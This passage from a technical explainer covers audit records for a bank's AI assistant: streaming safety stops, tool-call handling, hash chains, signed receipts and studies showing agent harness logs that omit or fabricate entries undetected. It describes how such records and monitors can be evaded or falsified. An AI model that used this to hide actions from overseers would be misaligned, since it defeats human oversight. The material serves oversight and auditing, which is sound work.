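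Continuing is usually better after a mistaken stop, because the customer sees the sentence completed, but after a correct stop it may leave the harmful text on the screen and give it to the second model as context. The host can rarely determine whether the stop was correct. AWS also requires the added message to contain the refused reply's partial output, so a developer who cuts out a doubtful sentence first can't count on the discount. If the bank's monitor stops a reply because of a stranger's name, it is safer to remove the text and start again, even though the customer will notice.

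A wrong stop can also affect later replies. With streaming off, the API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. This avoids paying for refusals that would probably recur, but a single false alarm can give the customer a different and perhaps less capable model for the rest of the conversation.

### Half-written payloads and tool calls

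Some programs try to repair an unfinished payload by adding the missing brackets, which can be worse than failing. If the model is writing an amount of 4000 and the halt comes after "40", the repaired payload may fit its schema and pass C4, and the app would then show a payment of $40. The host should discard any payload the model didn't finish, even if software could make it valid.

Anthropic also restricts continuation, perhaps for similar reasons. According to Anthropic's *Messages*, a discounted retry can't continue from partial output if the developer has set an output format or forced the model to call a tool. In other cases, only text and completed calls to server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's side, carry over. A call is complete only if the partial output includes its result. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a field in the refusal that indicates whether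 the developer's software may continue from the partial output.

Tools that run on the developer's side, such as the bank's account lookup, need more care. After a mid-stream fallback, Anthropic tells the developer to drop any calls to such tools that the first model made before the switch. But a call may be complete several seconds before the refusal arrives, so a host that runs each call as soon as it is complete may already have transferred money by the time the classifier stops the reply. The fallback model receives only the text of the partial output, not the tool call, so it may request the transfer again.

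The host can prevent this by waiting for the stop reason before it runs any tool whose effects it can't undo. It should also assign an identifier to each transfer the customer requests, so that the payment system rejects a second attempt. Repeating an account lookup does little harm, so the host can run lookups immediately and save the customer the wait.

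## Linking the record made before an action to the record made after it

After a halt, the bank may not know whether a transfer went through, and when a complaint arrives months later, it may not know whether anything checked the reply at all. Records let someone who wasn't there investigate whether the checks ran and what they found, though they can't stop a transfer or recall a released chunk. How much the records prove depends largely on who wrote them.

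### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash. But nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash, or to recover the data from the hash except by guessing.

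Changing one character changes the hash, so the writer and the checker must turn the same data into exactly the same bytes. This is easy to get wrong because JSON, the usual format for such records, lets software store the é in "José" either as the letter or as a numeric code, and the two give different hashes. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) includes a test case with accented letters to catch software that uses the wrong form.

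A digital signature shows who wrote a record and whether it has been changed since. The writer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The checker has to get the public key from somewhere other than the record, because a forger could enclose their own key. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) calls a signature checked against a key enclosed in the record worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance.

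In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 6. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later record. Whoever controls the software and its signing key can do that, so the chain protects against tampering by that person only if an outsider holds a recent hash from it.

### Two records for each action

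The bank's software can write a pre-action record and a post-action record for each action. The table shows the two pairs for the customer's question about September. Each record would also have a time and a signature.

| Record | Field | Account lookup | Reply to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action | Request hash | Tool name and account number | Everything the model reads before it writes |
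| | Policy version | Hash of the rule files | Hash of the rule files |
| | Decision | Allow | Allow |
| Post-action | Link | Hash of the lookup's pre-action record | Hash of the reply's pre-action record |
| | Output hash | Account record returned | Text and payload sent |
| | Verdicts | C2 satisfied | C1, C3 and C4 satisfied |

The request hash ties the decision to specific arguments. If the software approved a lookup of one account and then opened another, the hash of the second request won't match the approved hash.

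A policy label such as "version 12" is of little use to an auditor who can't obtain that version. Farley's draft specifies a hash that the auditor can recompute. The software hashes each rule file separately, lists the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. Joining the files before hashing would be ambiguous, since files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same result as files containing "a" and "bc". If the bank publishes the files, the auditor can confirm which rules applied without asking the bank for more information.

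The auditor can recompute some verdicts too. For C4 she needs only the payload, its schema and the hash that confirms she has the right payload. For C1 she needs the text, the list of what this customer may see, and the same version of the classifier. The record should therefore name the check and its version beside each verdict. Recomputing a C1 verdict confirms only that the classifier gave this answer, which may still be wrong.

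The link shows that the pre-action record was complete when the software wrote the post-action one, because nobody can compute the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet. It doesn't prove that the pre-action record came before the action, because a bank that forgot to run a check could write both records afterwards. To rule that out, the bank would have to get an outside timestamp on the first record before it acts. Sirkkavaara's format has an optional field for such timestamps on either record.

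### Recording a streamed reply

For a stream, the host needs a hash that is up to date after every chunk, because the reply may never reach its planned end. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to sign the outputs that a model's API returns, and builds such a running hash as follows:

1. Start with a hash computed from the request.
2. For each chunk, hash the chunk together with its number in the sequence.
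3. Join the result to the current running hash and hash the two together. This gives the new running hash.

In simplified notation, let H be SHA-256, ‖ mean "joined to", r be the request hash, and cᵢ be chunk i. Then R₀ = H(r) and Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ cᵢ)).

R₃₉, the hash after 39 chunks, depends on the request and on the content, order and number of the chunks. If someone later removes the twelfth chunk from the transcript, or presents the reply as the answer to a different question, the recomputed hash won't match. The auditor needs the chunks exactly as the host sent them, because dividing the same text differently gives a different hash.

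Suppose the fortieth chunk would complete another customer's name, and the monitor withholds it and halts the reply. The payload hasn't begun. The post-action record could then contain these entries, in addition to the link:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released text | Running hash after chunk 39, and the number 39 |
| Halt | Before chunk 40, with the time |
| Reason | C1 flagged, with the monitor's version and score |
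| Withheld text | A separate hash of chunk 40 |
| Verdicts on the released text | C1 and C4 satisfied, C3 violated |

C3 is violated because the host ended the reply without the notice. If the customer had disconnected at the same point, C3 would be undecided.

The withheld chunk needs its own hash. Without a separate hash, the bank could later produce any text and claim that the monitor had stopped it, so nobody could test whether the halt was justified. If the running hash of the released text included the withheld chunk, someone reading the record could conclude that the customer had received it. The running hash covers only what the host sent, since the host can't observe what appeared on the phone.

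In AEX, the party that vouches for the output signs the running hash on the last chunk and can also sign checkpoints along the way. If the stream breaks off after a valid checkpoint, the client can still verify the text up to that point. A host that deliberately stops the stream should also send a signed final chunk, or the client can't tell the stop from a lost connection. Guan's recommended verification states distinguish complete, truncated and altered streams but don't include the reason for a stop, so the host has to record it.

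Redaction complicates this. If the bank replaces a card number with a placeholder, the customer receives a different text from the one the model provider signed. AEX handles this with a chain of receipts. The provider signs a hash of its complete output, and each party that changes the text signs hashes of the text from before and after the change. The client can then confirm that only named parties altered the reply, but not that their changes were correct or necessary.

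Guan doesn't allow checkpoints on a changed stream, because they are proofs about the provider's original text. If the connection drops before the end of a redacted reply, the client has no proof for any of it. Even dividing the text into different chunks counts as a change, so a host that holds back the last 18 characters to look for card numbers would probably lose the provider's checkpoints, even if it never altered a word. The host could instead sign the outgoing stream as its own, but its checkpoints would then prove only what the host sent, not what the model produced.

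### When the second record is missing

A pre-action record can't contain the hash of the post-action record, which doesn't exist yet, so it looks the same whether or not anything followed it. If the bank finds an approved $500 transfer with no post-action record, the host may have crashed before sending the payment, or after sending it but before writing the record. Someone may also have lost or deleted the post-action record.

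Farley warns that an "allow" receipt records permission but doesn't show that the tool ran, and that a missing execution receipt doesn't show that the policy blocked the action. To find out whether the transfer went through, the bank has to check with the payment system, using the identifier assigned to the transfer.

The missing post-action record is still useful, as long as the host saves every pre-action record before it acts. After a crash, the unmatched pre-action records list every action that may have happened, and the bank can check each one. If the host saved the pre-action record only after acting, a crash could leave a completed transfer with no record.

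The same choice arises with streams. Suppose the host saves its running hash every ten chunks and crashes, and the last saved value covers 30 chunks. The host must have sent at least 30 chunks if it saves each value after sending the chunks it covers, and at most 30 if it saves the value first. Saving first is more useful for C1, because the bank can treat everything covered by the last value as disclosed and know that nothing else was.

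The case is simpler when the customer disconnects, because the host is still running. It can write a post-action record that gives the number of chunks sent and the verdicts on that partial output.

### Four published designs

Several people have published formats for such records. Three of the formats compared here are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. All three are individual submissions, not standards, and each expires within six months. The people who wrote them work for the projects or companies that develop the formats. AEX is a research preprint.

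| Design | Before the action | After the action | Streamed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley (Acta, revision 03, August 2026) | Signed decision, with optional policy hash | Separate receipt, mentioned but not defined as a type | No |
| Sirkkavaara (Vaara, revision 06, July 2026) | Signed decision, with hash of its evidence | Signed receipt linked to the decision | No |
| Schrock (EP-AEC, revision 02, July 2026) | Receipts in other formats, all for one action | Executor's signed hash of the observed effect | No |
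| Guan (AEX, March 2026) | Hash of the request | Signed connection between request and output | Yes |

Farley's draft is the most detailed about decisions. It defines six types of receipt, each of which can include the hash of the previous receipt. That hash covers the earlier receipt's signature as well as its content, so signing the same content again with a new key is detectable. The draft calls for a separate receipt for executions that ties the decision to the outcome, but none of the six types is designed for this.

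Sirkkavaara's format comes closest to the bank's pair of records. The execution receipt contains the decision receipt's hash and a one-time number copied from that receipt. It also gives the completion time, a status of "executed" or "refused", and, if the action ran, a hash that commits to the result. The signature covers the status, so nobody can relabel an executed transfer as refused without invalidating the receipt. Recording refusals helps the bank distinguish a denied action from one whose second record went missing.

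Other receipts show that someone approved an action. The draft *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes an "effect attestation" that records the result. Whoever carried out the action signs the approval's identifier and a hash of the observed effect. If the bank approved a $500 transfer and the payment system reports $5,000, the two hashes differ, and anyone holding both records can see the mismatch. Schrock makes clear that the attestation is only the executor's claim, though a false claim would still carry the executor's signature.

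This comparison works for a transfer because the bank knows in advance what the effect should be. A reply has no approved text to compare with, since the model hasn't written it yet. The post-action record of a reply therefore needs a verdict on each post-condition, but none of the four designs defines a field for that. The closest match is an optional list in Farley's receipts, which gives the state of each kind of evidence behind a decision. Its values include "satisfied", "failed" and "unverified", and developers may add their own kinds of evidence, so the bank could adapt it for C1 to C4.

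Farley's and Schrock's drafts both limit what a record can prove by its own contents. In Farley's draft, an evidence entry counts as independent support only if a separate party signed it with a key that the checker obtained elsewhere. Schrock's draft lets whoever relies on the records decide which are necessary. Otherwise the presenter could submit one weak receipt with a statement that one receipt is enough.

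### A valid chain with false contents

A harness is the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and altered the program so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified every time, as it was bound to, because the harness computed the hashes from the records it wrote, whether or not they were true. The test demonstrates how chains work more than it measures how often they fail.

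Unaltered software gave a more telling result. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was one of the misleading ones.

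Careful reading doesn't solve this. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one language model noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Panels of three people noticed 37% of the changes. In the aider test, one model called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

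Comparing two accounts worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of the exchanges between the harness and the model and the programs that ran. Checking the record against this ledger revealed omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and fabrications, which appeared only in the record. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Few operators could currently do this. The researchers examined sixteen agent frameworks, mainly by having a language model read the source code, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

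### What a complete record requires

Zhao shows why signing a log cannot replace the second account. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the agent's log lists two emails, both approved. Those may be the only emails the agent sent, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and its hash chain would be identical in both cases, so no one can establish from the log alone that the claim is true.

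Refuting the claim takes only one email without an approval, provided that the list of approvals is known to be complete. Similarly, if the bank claims that no reply in September broke C1, one confirmed leak disproves it. To support that claim, the bank needs a record of every reply from a point that all replies must pass through, such as a network gateway, and it would still depend on a fallible classifier to judge each one.

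Numbering the records helps with the narrower problem of detecting deletions. In Sirkkavaara's format, records can carry a sequence number and a running count. Deleting number 57 of 100 then leaves a visible gap, but if someone deletes the last ten, the remaining 90 look complete. The issuer can close the series with a final record that states the total, and an outside timestamp on the count covers the case where someone deletes that record too. None of these measures reveals a reply that the host never recorded, because such a reply never received a number.

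Farley notes the same weakness in his own chain, and adds that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide. A commitment to the count helps only if it is stored where the issuer can't rewrite it. An issuer could also keep two consistent chains and show a different one to each auditor. The auditors would notice only if they compared what they had received.

Sending hashes to an outsider costs little. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100 events by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. It then hashes that value together with the hash published for the previous batch and puts the result on a blockchain, at a reported cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events. The events stay off the blockchain. Parties that already agree on a trusted auditor or timestamping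 service don't need a blockchain. Recording an event added a median of 48 microseconds, about 1/400 of the time a model takes to write a token at 50 tokens a second. The design protects the events that reach the recorder, and the paper states that completeness is not a goal.

### Receipts signed by the recipient

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a design in which the service that receives an agent's call, rather than anything on the agent's side, records the call and signs the receipt. For a transfer, that service could be the payment network. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that lets others detect later changes. A dishonest host can't forge the receipt because it doesn't have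 the service's signing key.

Figuera reports that creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. Adoption is a harder problem than computing time, because services gain nothing by issuing receipts. Figuera states that no services issue them in 2026.

Figuera acknowledges other limits of the design. If the agent acts through a service that doesn't issue receipts, the owner sees nothing. A service could also cooperate with a dishonest operator. And a public log may not return every matching receipt, since proof that one receipt is in the log doesn't prove that there are no others. Owners could reduce this risk by searching several logs or downloading a whole log.

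The design helps the bank most with outside payments. A receipt for an account lookup would come from the bank's own database, so it would be independent of the assistant but not of the bank. The recipient of a streamed reply is the customer's phone, which runs the bank's app. In Figuera's design, the owner is whoever deploys the agent, in this case the bank, so a customer in a dispute would need the bank's cooperation to read the receipts.

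How independent a second record must be depends on who or what is under suspicion. Zhao treats a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as an independent writer. Such a gateway can expose a faulty harness or a hijacked agent. But a customer who suspects the bank itself would want a record from the payment network or from the company that supplies the model. Dai and colleagues found that one model provider's stored copies of the calls matched their own ledger exactly, so such records already exist in some cases.

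### Personal data in the records

A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. A computer that tests a billion hashes a second could try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds and recover the number from its hash. Payment amounts, dates and short replies such as "Yes" can be recovered the same way. A log that contains only hashes can therefore disclose another customer's data. Such data are most likely to appear in the records of outputs withheld for violating a post-condition.

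The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the software adds to the data before hashing and keeps secret. An attacker would then have to guess the salt as well. In Farley's scheme for hashing individual fields, every field needs its own salt of at least 16 bytes, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ values. The bank has to store the salts apart from the log, since anyone who has both only needs to guess the data. To let an auditor check one field, the bank gives her that field's value and salt.

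Alternatively, the software can use a keyed hash, which mixes one secret key into every hash so that the same phone number always gives the same result. The bank can then find every record that concerns one number, but anyone who reads the log can also see which records concern the same number. Fresh salts prevent this but make the records harder to search.

AEX uses a variant in which the client adds a random number to its request. The running hash of a streamed reply starts from the request, so the number protects that reply as well. The hash of a reply sent in one piece doesn't include the number, and Guan warns that short or predictable outputs may be guessable.

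Even a careful format can expose sensitive content. Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts, but an optional field for the hash of a large input or output may also include the first 256 characters of that input or output. For the bank's account record, those characters could contain a name and a balance. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content of each event under a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events receives only three keys. But their log also contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so short or predictable content would still need a salt.

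Records also have to expire. Deleting a whole record from the middle of a chain breaks the chain, but the bank can delete the text and the salt and keep the hash. The chain still verifies, and the hash no longer helps anyone recover the data. Farley allows salts derived from one secret per person, provided that deleting one person's secret doesn't affect anyone else's records. The bank might keep a withheld chunk and its salt for a month so that staff can review the halt, then delete both. The bank can't remove anything from a blockchain, so no plain hash of personal data should go there. Zhao recommends that the second writer, too, keep only the fields needed to decide a claim, with limits on access and storage time.

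### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be capable of logging events automatically for its whole lifetime. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed this and the other high-risk duties. Zhao reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. An assistant that only explains a customer's balance is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses her creditworthiness would fall under Annex III.

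According to Zhao, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. A bank could therefore have logs that meet the requirement and still be unable to show that no reply disclosed another customer's data.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval in September. An IETF working group has also adopted a draft on agent identity, though none has adopted the three receipt drafts. The identity draft requires audit records that reveal tampering, but Zhao points out that its minimum fields leave out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A record with only those fields could show that the bank's assistant requested a transfer without showing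 who received the money.
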